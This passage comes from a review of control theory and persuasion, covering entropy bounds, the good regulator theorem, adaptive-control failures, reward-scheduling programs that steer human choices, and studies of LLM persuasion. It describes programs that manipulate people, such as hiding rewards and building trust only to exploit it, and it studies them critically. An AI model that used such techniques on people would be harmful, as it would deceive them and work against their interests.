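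The condition matters because many responses don't meet it. For example, a large enough discount may answer most of the 12 objections at once. The law also assumes that the regulator responds after the disturbance has occurred, so the salesperson doesn't have to foresee the customer's objection, but does have to recognize it and have enough replies.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a value on recognizing the present state. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. Their main result is

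Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*.

The left side is the reduction in the system's entropy that a closed-loop controller achieves. The right side is the largest reduction possible without measuring the system's state, plus *I*, the information that the controller gathers about that state. Each bit of information gathered therefore allows the controller to reduce the entropy by at most one extra bit.

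Touchette and Lloyd's example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or reverse it, like a push button that toggles a light in another room. Someone who wants the light off but can't see it has no useful strategy, since pressing the button is as likely to turn it on as off. Looking once provides one bit of information, which is enough to get the light off every time. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* adds an unreliable sensor. If the person misjudges the light 10% of the time, it ends up on 10% of the time. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, which is exactly how much information the faulty sensor supplied.

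A person with a separate "off" button would not need to look at the light first, because the button has the same result whatever state the light is in. Similarly, a persuader whose argument moves everyone in the same direction gains little from reading the listener. Reading the listener is useful when the right message depends on the listener's state, as when reassurance helps a nervous customer but bores a confident one.

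The bound sets a maximum on how much a controller can reduce entropy, which the controller may not reach. It also doesn't account for whether the system ends up in the desired state. For example, a salesperson who made every customer certain never to buy would still have reduced entropy. The bound covers only a single measurement followed by a single action, and *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) treats repeated actions separately.

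For systems that drift away from their target if left alone, the data-rate theorem gives a figure for continuing control. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, state a version that they credit to Nair and Evans. A linear system has certain independent directions of motion, and in each one a deviation grows or shrinks by a fixed factor per step. To stabilize the system, the sensor must send the controller more than

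*R* = the sum of log₂ |growth factor| over all the growing directions

bits per step. If deviations double in one direction and quadruple in another, for example, the minimum is 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

To see why, suppose the system has one unstable direction, in which the deviation doubles at every step. If the controller knows only that the deviation lies between −1 and 1, then one step later it lies between −2 and 2. The controller learns from a one-bit message which half of that range contains the deviation and shifts that half back to the center, so the range is again −1 to 1. The uncertainty stays constant at one bit per step, grows at lower rates and shrinks at higher ones. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes a similar result for holding a nonlinear system near an equilibrium point.

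These rates are modest. A yes or no carries up to one bit, and a sentence can carry many more, although a polite customer's "maybe" may carry almost none about what they believe. The minimum rate is zero for a system that is stable on its own, but such a system settles where its own dynamics take it, which may not be where the controller wants it. If an attitude keeps returning to its old value, the persuader's difficulty is having enough influence to hold it somewhere else. The theorem also assumes that the controller already knows the growth factors and the effect of its input, so it only has to receive information about the present state at each step.

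### Does a good controller have to contain a model?

The strongest claim on this subject is the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Taken literally, it suggests that a persuader who reliably steers someone must have a model of that person, which would undercut the idea that feedback can replace detailed understanding.

In their proof, Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Suppose that in some state of the system, a regulator chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes. Always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall would concentrate the outcomes and lower their entropy, so the original regulator was not the best. The best regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state. If several actions produce that outcome, the simplest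 such regulator uses only one of them. Its action is then a function of the system's state, and this function is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

In the good regulator theorem, a regulator models a system if the system's state determines the regulator's action. By that definition, a thermostat that switches on when the room is cold and off when it is warm models the room. So does a regulator that does the same thing in every state, if that is the best policy. The alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized the theorem on these grounds in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The regulator in the theorem sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer, and the proof shows little more than that the best regulators don't randomize needlessly. The theorem doesn't require the regulator to represent how the system works or what it will do next.

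Wentworth proposed a stronger version. His regulator receives only partial data about the system and must summarize them before it is given one of many possible objectives. If the range of objectives is wide enough, the best summary must preserve the probability of every possible state of the system, given the data. Such a summary is much closer to a model in the ordinary sense. But this result depends on the variety of objectives, and a salesperson trying to sell one car has a single objective. The required summary is also an estimate of the system's state, which in a conversation means where the customer stands now.

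The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, has firmer consequences for engineers. A controller must contain a copy of the process that generates a persistent disturbance if it is to eliminate the long-run error and keep doing so when the plant's properties change slightly. The integral term of a PID controller is the simplest case. A constant disturbance comes from a process that keeps a number unchanged, and the integral term, a running total of the error, also stays unchanged once the error is zero. The shower guest canceled the tank's steady cooling in this way.

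The same guest would no longer reach the target temperature if the cooling kept speeding up. Suppose the tank removes 1° on one turn, 1.1° on the next, 1.2° on the one after, and so on. With the earlier settings, the water settles 1° too cold, because the running total has to keep rising to match the growing loss, and it rises only while there is an error. Removing that error requires a second running total that adds up the values of the first. If a disturbance rises and falls regularly, the controller needs a part that oscillates at the same frequency.

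The copy models the disturbance, though, not the plant. A persuader who faces steady opposition from a customer's spouse needs only to increase the pressure until it offsets the opposition. If the customer's enthusiasm fades every Monday, the persuader needs some representation of the weekly cycle to cancel the effect completely. This is a limited kind of prediction, because the persuader expects a known pattern to continue but may still have no idea what the customer will say on Monday. A persuader who can tolerate a small error doesn't need to represent the cycle at all.

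A more recent theorem comes closer to requiring a real forecast. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that if an agent can pursue many different goals, including long sequences of subgoals, anyone who can observe its choices can extract from them an approximate model of its environment. The model estimates the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

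An observer can extract a probability from the agent by making it choose between two goals. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a certain action turns a light green. The agent must attempt the action 100 times, but first it must commit to one of two goals, that the light will turn green at most *r* times or more than *r* times. A competent agent picks the more likely one. The observer raises *r* until the agent changes its choice, and if that happens at about 30, the probability is about 0.3. The guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals.

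If one person is the agent's whole environment, those probabilities describe how that person responds, and feedback was supposed to make such individual knowledge unnecessary. But the theorem covers agents that succeed at a wide range of long tasks in an environment whose state they can see and whose rules stay fixed. Richens and colleagues also proved that the argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because the probabilities can't be inferred from their choices. The guest in the shower is such an agent, and so is a persuader who only tries to move one opinion slightly closer to a target at each turn. This exception would not cover a persuader who could lead the same person through any long sequence of beliefs and decisions on request.

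### When a controller learns the wrong thing

An adaptive controller that lacks a model can build one as it runs, but this is risky. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, argues that engineers had good reason to distrust adaptive control, because several well-regarded methods had flaws that took time to discover and usually appeared as unexpected instability.

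One of his examples is the MIT rule, an early method that adjusts a setting in whichever direction seems to reduce the squared error. Åström's analysis of a closely related rule shows how this can go wrong. That rule adjusts a single setting by multiplying the error by the signal the controller is meant to follow. If the signal rises and falls at one steady frequency and the plant lags it by more than a quarter of a cycle, the product has the wrong sign on average, so the controller keeps moving its setting away from the correct value. With a mixture of frequencies, the outcome depends on which ones dominate.

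The stability proofs assume that the controller's model is at least as complex as the plant. Charles Rohrs and colleagues (1985) produced the best-known counterexample in which this assumption fails. They took a simple plant that responds over about a second and added two reactions roughly fifteen times as fast, which the controller's model left out. These reactions made almost no difference to slow changes, and a controller with a fixed feedback gain anywhere from zero to about 17 would have kept the plant stable. But when a small, steady oscillation entered the measurements at a frequency where the true plant lagged by half a cycle, the adaptive controller acted to cancel it. Because its simplified model could not account for the measurements, its gain rose slowly until it passed the limit and the loop became unstable.

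According to Anderson, Rohrs's counterexample was an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He doesn't accept that conclusion, and he presents remedies along with the failures. But more than twenty years after Rohrs's work, El Rifai wrote that real systems typically violate the conditions that the stability guarantees require, because of digital effects, actuator limits and dynamics that the model omits. In practice, stability still depended on careful tuning.

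Bursting, another failure that Anderson reviews, can follow a long period of success. Once an adaptive controller holds the output steady, the measurements hardly vary, so they contain little information about the plant. The controller's estimates can then drift without causing any visible error, until the loop becomes unstable and the output swings wildly. These swings provide enough information for the controller to correct its estimates, and the output settles until the next burst. Engineers can prevent this by adding small test signals or by stopping the adaptation when the measurements are uninformative. Someone who has stopped checking how an agreeable friend really feels may be similarly surprised.

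Anderson also points out that a model identified while one controller is running may be valid only for a limited range of controllers. This limit applies to any controller that learns, because the data cover only the plant's behavior under the current controller. A new controller based on those data may push the plant into behavior they don't cover. Similarly, a persuader who has learned how someone responds to gentle suggestions has little evidence about how they would respond to an ultimatum.

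The most serious failure was the crash of an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, on November 15, 1967, which killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), it was the first aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, and as of 2014 the only one.

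The X-15's response to its controls differed greatly between thick and thin air, which made it a natural candidate for adaptive control. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that its controller, the MH-96, monitored the frequencies where instability would first appear as oscillations. It raised the gain when it found no oscillations and lowered it when they appeared, so it always worked near the edge of instability. Pilots generally rated the aircraft with the MH-96 at least as highly as the two X-15s with conventional controllers, and it had flown 64 times before the accident.

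Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. About a minute after launch, electrical arcing from an experiment on the wingtip disturbed the aircraft's systems. Adams reported malfunction lights, while ground control kept assuring him he was on course. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin about four minutes into the flight. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up after another 17 seconds.

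Analysts differ over how much of this to blame on the adaptive controller. Dydek and colleagues, who believed that no recorded flight data had survived, simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. Their model reproduced the drift, the dive and the oscillation, and they concluded that the fault had changed the aircraft too much for the MH-96 to adapt. Barshi and colleagues worked from the telemetry, so their account is better documented. They identify the arcing as the trigger and also blame the cockpit display, the pilot's workload and ground control's failure to abort. But the MH-96 was known to oscillate near maximum gain, and they conclude that it made the emergency fatal because the loads from its oscillations destroyed the aircraft. They add that Adams would probably have prevented those loads if he had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual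 control.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern controller, which recovered from the same simulated fault. They claim it would have brought every X-15 flight home safely, but one simulation is far from enough to support that. Like the MH-96, the new controller was adaptive, but it started with much more information: a set of models of the aircraft at different speeds and altitudes, the exact limits of the aircraft's control surfaces, and a description of how a damaged surface would behave.

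## Can a program steer people's choices by reacting to each one?

Steering by feedback is easiest to test when a person has only two possible responses and a program can read them without error. In 2019, Dan and Loewenstein of the Hebrew University set up such a test as a contest, the Choice Engineering Competition. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, they asked whether quantitative models, which calculate how likely a person is to pick each option next, could influence choices more effectively than psychological rules of thumb. Some entries followed a fixed plan (open-loop steering) and others reacted to each participant (closed-loop steering), so the contest also lets us compare the two approaches.

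### A hundred choices and fifty rewards

Each participant chose 100 times between two sides of a screen, trying to collect as many one-cent rewards as possible. After each choice, they learned whether it had earned a reward, but not what the other side would have paid. They didn't know that an algorithm decided where the rewards went. It could place a reward on one side, on both or on neither, and was designed to draw as many choices as possible to a target side.

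The algorithm had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side. A reward on the side the participant did not choose was lost but still counted toward the 25. The algorithm therefore couldn't put fewer rewards on the side it was steering participants away from, but it could place them when the participant was unlikely to choose that side.

In the static track of the Choice Engineering Competition, which was open to anyone, entrants submitted one fixed schedule of rewards for all participants. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules satisfy the rules, so an entrant with a model of choice could use a computer to search for a good one. An entrant without a model might put all the target side's rewards at the beginning and all the other side's at the end, relying on first impressions. In the dynamic track, entrants submitted a program that placed each reward based on the participant's earlier choices.

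The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person faced one algorithm, and the organizers assigned more people to the algorithms that were doing better.

### How the winning program worked

The most successful entry was a reactive program called RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, explain that it relied on people's tendency to like finding a pattern and keeping it going, and to dislike seeing it break. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the two designers recalls that the idea arose when colleagues clicking through test versions of some fixed schedules kept making remarks such as "I think I've figured out the logic."

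RaCaS began by rewarding every second choice of the target side. After the participant had time to notice this pattern, the program lengthened the interval between rewards, so there was a new pattern to discover. Toward the end, it shortened the interval again.

| Choices | Reward on the target side |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second choice of that side |
| 12–25 | Every third |
| 26–40 | Every fourth |
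| 41–60 | Every fifth |
| 61–80 | Every fourth |
| 81–100 | Every third |

The pattern stopped if the participant tried the other side and resumed only when they had committed to the target side again. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, RaCaS switched to an easier version of the pattern to draw the participant back.

RaCaS hid most of the other side's rewards by placing them on the same trials as rewards on the target side. Participants following the pattern expected to win on the target side on those trials, so they had little reason to try the other side. RaCaS saved any rewards it hadn't hidden this way for the final trials.

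RaCaS contained no equation for the participant and never calculated the probability of the next choice. Like a thermostat, it had a set response to each kind of deviation. Its designers still needed a crude model of people, since they had to be right that regularity attracts people and that losing it puts them off. They also adjusted the program by repeatedly testing it on people, much as Ziegler and Nichols tuned their controllers.

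### How far RaCaS moved people

The 262 participants who faced RaCaS chose the target side 69.8% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they were indifferent. The two slightly different versions entered averaged 70.4% and 69.2%. They beat the best fixed schedule by about 5.5 and 4.5 percentage points, which puts that schedule at about 65%.

That fixed schedule came from a computational model of choice. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concluded from the competition that designing with such models was the most successful method. This fits the result for fixed schedules, but RaCaS, which uses no quantitative model, did better.

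Most of the effect did not require feedback. A plan that did not adapt to the individual gained about 15 points over indifference, and RaCaS gained about 20. Even the extra 5 points may not be due to feedback alone. The designers of RaCaS also entered a fixed schedule based on intuition, which drew about 64% and was statistically indistinguishable from the model-based winner. That schedule relied on first impressions and hidden rewards, whereas RaCaS added an evolving pattern, so the two entries differed in the psychology they used as well as in whether they reacted. But a pattern that breaks whenever the participant strays requires feedback. Reacting was not enough by itself, since all the other reactive entries did worse than RaCaS.

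Participants also varied widely around the average. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect size of 1.16, meaning that the average was 1.16 standard deviations above 50%, so the standard deviation was about 17 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about two thirds of participants chose the target side between 53% and 87% of the time, and about one in eight chose it no more than half the time.

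One possible reason is that people already had their own preferences. *Rooted in Choice* reports that individuals consistently favor one of two seemingly identical options, and that these biases persist for a long time and resist feedback. It suggests that measuring such a bias may be more effective than trying to change it. The competition did not test whether such biases made some participants harder to steer.

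RaCaS would not meet the definition of control that Chin and colleagues propose, which requires reliably achieving a goal. It shifted the balance of most people's choices, but it could not guarantee any particular choice, and on average about three in ten choices went the other way.

An effect size of 1.16 is still large for this kind of influence. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast it with a meta-analysis that put the average effect of nudges at only 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the two figures are not closely comparable, because averaging 100 choices per person removes much of the randomness in individual choices, which makes the standard deviation smaller and the effect size larger than for a single decision.

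It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the appeal of patterns. Because RaCaS hid the other side's rewards, participants found roughly three rewards on the target side for every one on the other. Each choice of the target side also gave the program another chance to hide a reward, which made the other side look even worse. Someone who ignored patterns and chose the side where they had won most often would also have come to prefer the target side. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the appeal of predictability from the appeal of feeling in control, or from direct reinforcement.

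Participants who followed the program's lead generally earned less. Those who made 40% to 60% of their choices on the target side collected an average of 28 rewards, while the rest collected 24.6. The overall average was about 25, no better than clicking at random. Participants were trying to make money, and a hidden program selected the evidence they saw so that they would misjudge where the money was. This is closer to manipulation than a change of opinion would be, although the typical loss was only about three cents.

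### When the model behind the feedback is wrong

Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein had simulated what a good or bad model would do for a schedule. Their simulated participants followed Q-learning, a standard model of learning from reward. A Q-learner keeps an estimate *Q* of what each option pays. After choosing an option and receiving a reward *r* (1 or 0), it updates that option's estimate:

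*Q*(new) = *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the learner revises its estimates. The learner usually chooses the option with the higher estimate but sometimes picks the other.

Dan and Loewenstein optimized some schedules for Q-learners and others for a rival model of choice called CATIE, then tested them all on Q-learners. For the reactive schedules, they trained neural networks to place each reward based on past choices and rewards.

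| Schedule | Q-learners' choices drawn to the target side |
|---|---|
| Fixed, target side's rewards first and the other side's last | 55% |
| Fixed, optimized for the right model | 64% |
| Fixed, optimized for the wrong model | 53% |
| Reactive, optimized for the right model | 70% |
| Reactive, optimized for the wrong model | 52% |

Reacting to each choice added 6 points when the program's model was right but almost nothing when it was wrong. With the wrong model, the program did worse than the simple plan that used no model.

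In the shower example, feedback made up for a poor estimate of the tap because the guest was wrong only about how strongly the water would respond. The neural network, however, had learned a whole set of responses, one for each history of choices and rewards, by practicing on CATIE learners. When those responses failed on Q-learners, nothing in the program changed them. It had accurate information about what the learner had just done but, like the guest with the backward tap, used the wrong rule for responding. It also had a limited number of rewards and couldn't take back any it had misplaced.

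A program can avoid this problem by having no model of people at all. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues had 304 people play hackers in a 50-round game. In each round, the player could attack one of five computers, gaining points if it was real and losing points if it was a decoy. A program with a limited budget chose which computers to turn into decoys.

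One version of the program used the same decoys every time, and players averaged 612 points against it. A second version chose decoys at random, with probabilities taken from game theory, and players averaged 248. The third version adapted as it played. It rated each computer by its average gain from using that computer as a decoy, added a bonus for computers it had seldom used, and picked the best set within its budget. Players averaged only 173 against this version, although it had "no concept of an opponent".

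Its task was easier than RaCaS's, because it only had to put decoys where players tended to go, not lead them to a chosen computer. It may have done better than the random program partly because its rule favored different computers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of feedback.

### A program that practiced on simulated people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead built a detailed statistical model of how people choose. Their method had three steps.

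1. They collected data from people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict each person's next action from their previous actions and the results. This network served as a simulated human.
2. They trained a second program to steer the simulated human. It learned by trial and error, earning a score whenever the simulated human did what the researchers wanted. Training on real people would have taken far too long.
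3. They stopped the training and tested the second program on new people.

The first task followed the rules of the competition, with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the simulated human on data from 484 people and tested the steering program on 157 others. On average, the program drew 70% of their choices to the target side, compared with 76% of the simulated human's choices. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed. More generally, they warn that a steering program may push people into situations absent from the original data, where the simulated human may predict their choices poorly.

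They repeated the wrong-model test by training one program on Q-learners and another on simulated humans, then exchanging the learners.

| Program trained on | Tested on | Choices drawn to the target side |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | Q-learners | 73% |
| Q-learners | Simulated humans | 58% |
| Simulated humans | Simulated humans | 76% |
| Simulated humans | Q-learners | 55% |
| Simulated humans | Real people | 70% |

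In simulations, the program began with a run of rewards on the target side. Once the simulated human had settled there, the program used up the other side's rewards when they would not be seen, and rewarded the target side only occasionally. Some learners tended to return to the target side right after trying the other side and getting no reward, so the program placed a reward on the other side just as they left it.

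In the second task, the program's aim was to cause mistakes. People saw 350 shapes, one after another, and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90% of them, but not for the rare kind. The program chose when the rare shapes appeared. It placed more of them toward the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but spread them out enough that people couldn't just be alert for a short burst. The 139 people in this test averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

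This program ran in open loop. It had used data on 770 people to learn when mistakes were likely, but it received no information about the person it was trying to steer. The increase of about two errors therefore came entirely from knowledge of people in general. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test a reactive version, so it is unknown how much feedback would have added.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could send any number of them to the program, which played the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the program returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a simulated investor on the choices of 232 people who had played against random repayments. They then trained two steering programs, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings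 equal.

The profit-seeking program, tested on 209 people, began with generous repayments and then cut them sharply, returning nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, the program repaid up to 75% to encourage them to invest more. It earned significantly more than random repayments or the fair program did.

The fair program, tested on 155 people, also had to build trust. If an investor sends 10 of their 20 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, leaving each player with 20. But if the investor sends only 4, they keep 16 while the trustee receives 12, and any repayment would widen the gap. The program therefore repaid generously in early rounds to encourage larger investments. Its games ended with a significantly smaller gap in earnings than those played with the random or profit-seeking trustees.

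Both programs took an immediate loss to earn more in later rounds. A simple feedback rule for increasing the trustee's profit in every round would never have repaid anything. The better strategy depended on how investors generally respond to generosity, which the programs learned by practicing complete games with the simulated investor.

### What the programs knew about the individual

Dezfouli and colleagues' programs used the same networks and settings for everyone, and started each session with no information about the person's age, background or past behavior. In the two reactive tasks, the only information about the person came from the record of their moves and the results so far in that session. The simulated human converted this record into a running summary, which it passed to the steering program along with the probability of each possible next move.

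The programs therefore predicted each person's moves one at a time. They did so by applying general patterns to the person's recent behavior, so two people with the same record would have received the same prediction. The simulated humans were also small for neural networks. In *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan list ten memory units for the first task's network, eight for the second and three for the trust game.

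In the first task, Dezfouli and colleagues' program did not do visibly better than RaCaS, which made no numerical forecasts and also drew about 70%. The tests were separate, so they can't rule out a modest difference, but both used Mechanical Turk workers and the same rates of pay. When participants strayed, RaCaS withdrew its pattern until they came back, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues' program briefly made the target side more rewarding. Despite this difference, both programs hid the other side's rewards, which may account for much of their success.

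A simple reactive rule also matched a trained program in a study of groups. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had groups of four people share a pool of up to 200 units. In each round, a program distributed units among the players, who could keep them or return some to the pool, where returned units grew by 40%. If the players kept too much, the pool ran out. As in Dezfouli and colleagues' work, the program was trained on simulated players. Real groups took home about two and a half times as much under the trained program as under the best of three other simple rules.

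Koster and colleagues then studied what the program did and wrote a simple rule to imitate it. The rule divides a fraction *w* of the pool equally and distributes the rest in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round, with

*w* = (*R*/200)²²,

where *R* is the number of units in the pool. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. When it is 90% full, the players share only about 10% of it equally, and the rest goes to those who contributed. In the next experiment, groups under this rule did about as well as groups under the trained program. A retrained program later produced higher total earnings, but divided them less equally, and players preferred the simple rule.

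The rule runs without predicting what any player will do, but detailed prediction helped in designing it. Koster and colleagues discovered the rule by analyzing a program that had trained on simulated people, and they chose its exponent of 22 by testing different values on simulated players.

### What the games leave out

CSIRO's *AIs influence on human decision making* (2021), a news release from the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, quotes him calling the implications of his research "potentially quite staggering", though he described the research as theoretical. The games were much simpler than a conversation. In each round of the competition task, the program could only place a reward on the left, on the right, on both sides or on neither. The person replied with one of two clicks, and that click was the behavior the program was trying to change. A persuader has countless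 possible messages and has to infer from an ambiguous reply whether the other person's belief has changed.

The stakes were also small. Rewards in the competition could add at most 50 cents to a participant's pay, and the two sides of the screen meant nothing to them. Someone choosing a car or a candidate may have firm opinions, advice from friends and time to think. The researchers measured choices only during the session, so the results don't show whether a preference for one side would have lasted beyond it.

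Participants in the competition had little reason to be suspicious, because nobody had told them that an algorithm was trying to bias their choices, whereas a car buyer knows what the salesperson wants. If participants had known that each side held exactly 25 rewards, those who had found few on one side could have worked out that many might remain there. They could then have checked that side in the final trials, when RaCaS had to place any remaining rewards it had not already hidden.

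## Does reading a person's replies make a persuader more effective?

The effect of feedback is harder to test in conversations than in games, partly because human persuaders differ in skill and vary what they say. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such experiments much easier because the same model can write a single message for one group and hold thousands of conversations with another. If the conversations change more minds, reading the replies may be the reason. So far the results conflict, and no experiment has separated the effect of reading replies from the other effects of conversation.

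### Conversations against single messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that conversation persuades people more than a static message does. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, the researchers instructed 19 models to argue for set positions on political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Some participants instead read a 200-word static message by one of the same models. Conversation moved people further than the static message by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5, which implies that the static messages moved people about 7 points.

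Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also expected conversation to win, but it didn't. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on school education. GPT-4 argued against each participant's own view in one of four ways:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to what the participant had said about themselves in a survey
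- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model offered no arguments of its own and tried to draw out the person's own reasons for changing their mind

Argyle and colleagues predicted that the effects would increase in that order, but the first three had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest, with no clear effect on immigration attitudes. Overall, the effects ranged from about 2.5 to 4 points. The interview depends more than the other methods on what the person says, so if feedback were the main source of persuasion, it should have done well.

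A medical trial had a similar result. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. The model either wrote one message or held a motivational interview by chat, and in both cases it had personal details such as the participant's age and gender. Compared with an unrelated short story, the message raised people's intention to take a stool test by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the interview raised it by 13.8 points. For colonoscopies, the message did slightly better than the interview. Neither difference between the message and the interview was statistically significant.

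*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) tested this with both human and AI partners. Its 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions about Israeli public policy, then either read a partner's paragraphs or discussed the questions with a partner on the messaging app Telegram. With an AI partner, people changed 18.4% of their answers after reading and 19.2% after a discussion. With a human partner, the figures were 21.2% and 23.6%. But the human partners' only instruction was to cover all the topics, so they may not have been trying to move anyone toward a particular answer.

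The last column of the table gives the smallest extra effect that each study would have had a good chance, usually about 80%, of detecting. Argyle and colleagues published their own figure, and the others are rough calculations from the published results.

| Study | Effect of the single message | Extra effect of conversation | Smallest extra effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | about 7.2 points | 2.9 | 2.5 or less |
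| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | about 6.9 points | 3.6 | 3.1 or less |
| Argyle and colleagues | 2.5 to 4 points | none clear | 1.5 to 2 |
| Sehgal and colleagues, stool test | 12.9 points | 0.9 | about 7 |
| Havin and Kleinman, AI partner | 18.4% of answers | 0.8 | about 10 |

The three studies that found no advantage could reliably detect one only if conversation was about 50% more effective than the single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found gains of about that size or a little smaller. All three studies could therefore have missed the advantage if conversation increases a message's effect by a fixed proportion, though Argyle and colleagues should have detected it if conversation adds about three points on every topic. Their conversations were also shorter, lasting a few minutes at most.

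*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies comparing models with human persuaders and found no significant difference between eight tests that used one-shot messages and four that used conversations. These tests were too few to rule out a modest advantage for either format.

### What else a conversation adds

A conversation usually contains more text than a single message, so even a clear advantage for conversation would not show that feedback caused it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested political conversations that were also about seven turns long. In the typical one, the chatbot wrote 614 words and the person wrote 68. If the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments were similar, they contained about three times as much argument as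 the 200-word message.

A conversation also takes more time and attention. In the screening trial, people spent an average of three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the single message. Someone who has to reply can't skim and has to put their own view into words. Any of this might change a person's mind even if the persuader ignored the replies.

A conversation and a fixed message can also differ in content. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump. A five-turn conversation with a model reduced conspiracy beliefs significantly more than a fact sheet about the attempt or an irrelevant chat did. Some participants thought the attempt was fake and others thought it was an inside job, so a persuader had to know which theory to rebut, but everyone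 who got the fact sheet got the same one. One question at the start could have revealed which theory a person believed, so the result doesn't show that reading their later replies helps.

Two experiments came closer to holding the content constant. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) gave persuaders a goal like a thermostat's. They had to move people toward the midpoint of a seven-point scale of opinion about immigration, whichever side they started on. GPT-4o and paid human persuaders received the same list of arguments and could choose among them during a live chat. A third group of participants only read the list. All three methods reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them.

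People in Walter's AI group felt more strongly than people in the other groups that their partner had addressed their concerns. But this feeling did not predict opinion change once Walter accounted for how much people had learned and how much they trusted the source. That analysis is only correlational, but it suggests that a persuader can be responsive, and seem so to the other person, without being more persuasive.

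In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about false rumors with 5,432 American voters just before the 2024 election. An AI system presented the same information either as an article or in a conversation. The two formats reduced belief in the rumors by similar amounts. The conversation may have done more for people's general trust in elections, but only a tenth of participants received an article, so the comparison was imprecise.

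Replies can also influence the persuader. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people either read static statements or debated a controversial topic with a model that had a fixed opinion to defend. The participants hardly changed their minds, but the model's position moved steadily toward theirs. A persuader that accommodates its target can lose its own aim, unlike a thermostat, whose setting does not drift toward the room's temperature.

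### The missing test

To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would need what psychologists call a yoked design, in which two people receive the same messages, written in response to only one of them. Suppose Anna argues about rent control with a chatbot, which bases each message on what she has just said. Ben starts with the same opinion. He receives Anna's messages in the same order and at the same pace, and he types replies that the chatbot never sees. Both read the same arguments and spend the same time forming answers, but only Anna's replies affect the messages. If the researchers repeat this with many pairs, and the people in Anna's role shift further toward the chatbot's position than those in Ben's, the difference measures the value of feedback.

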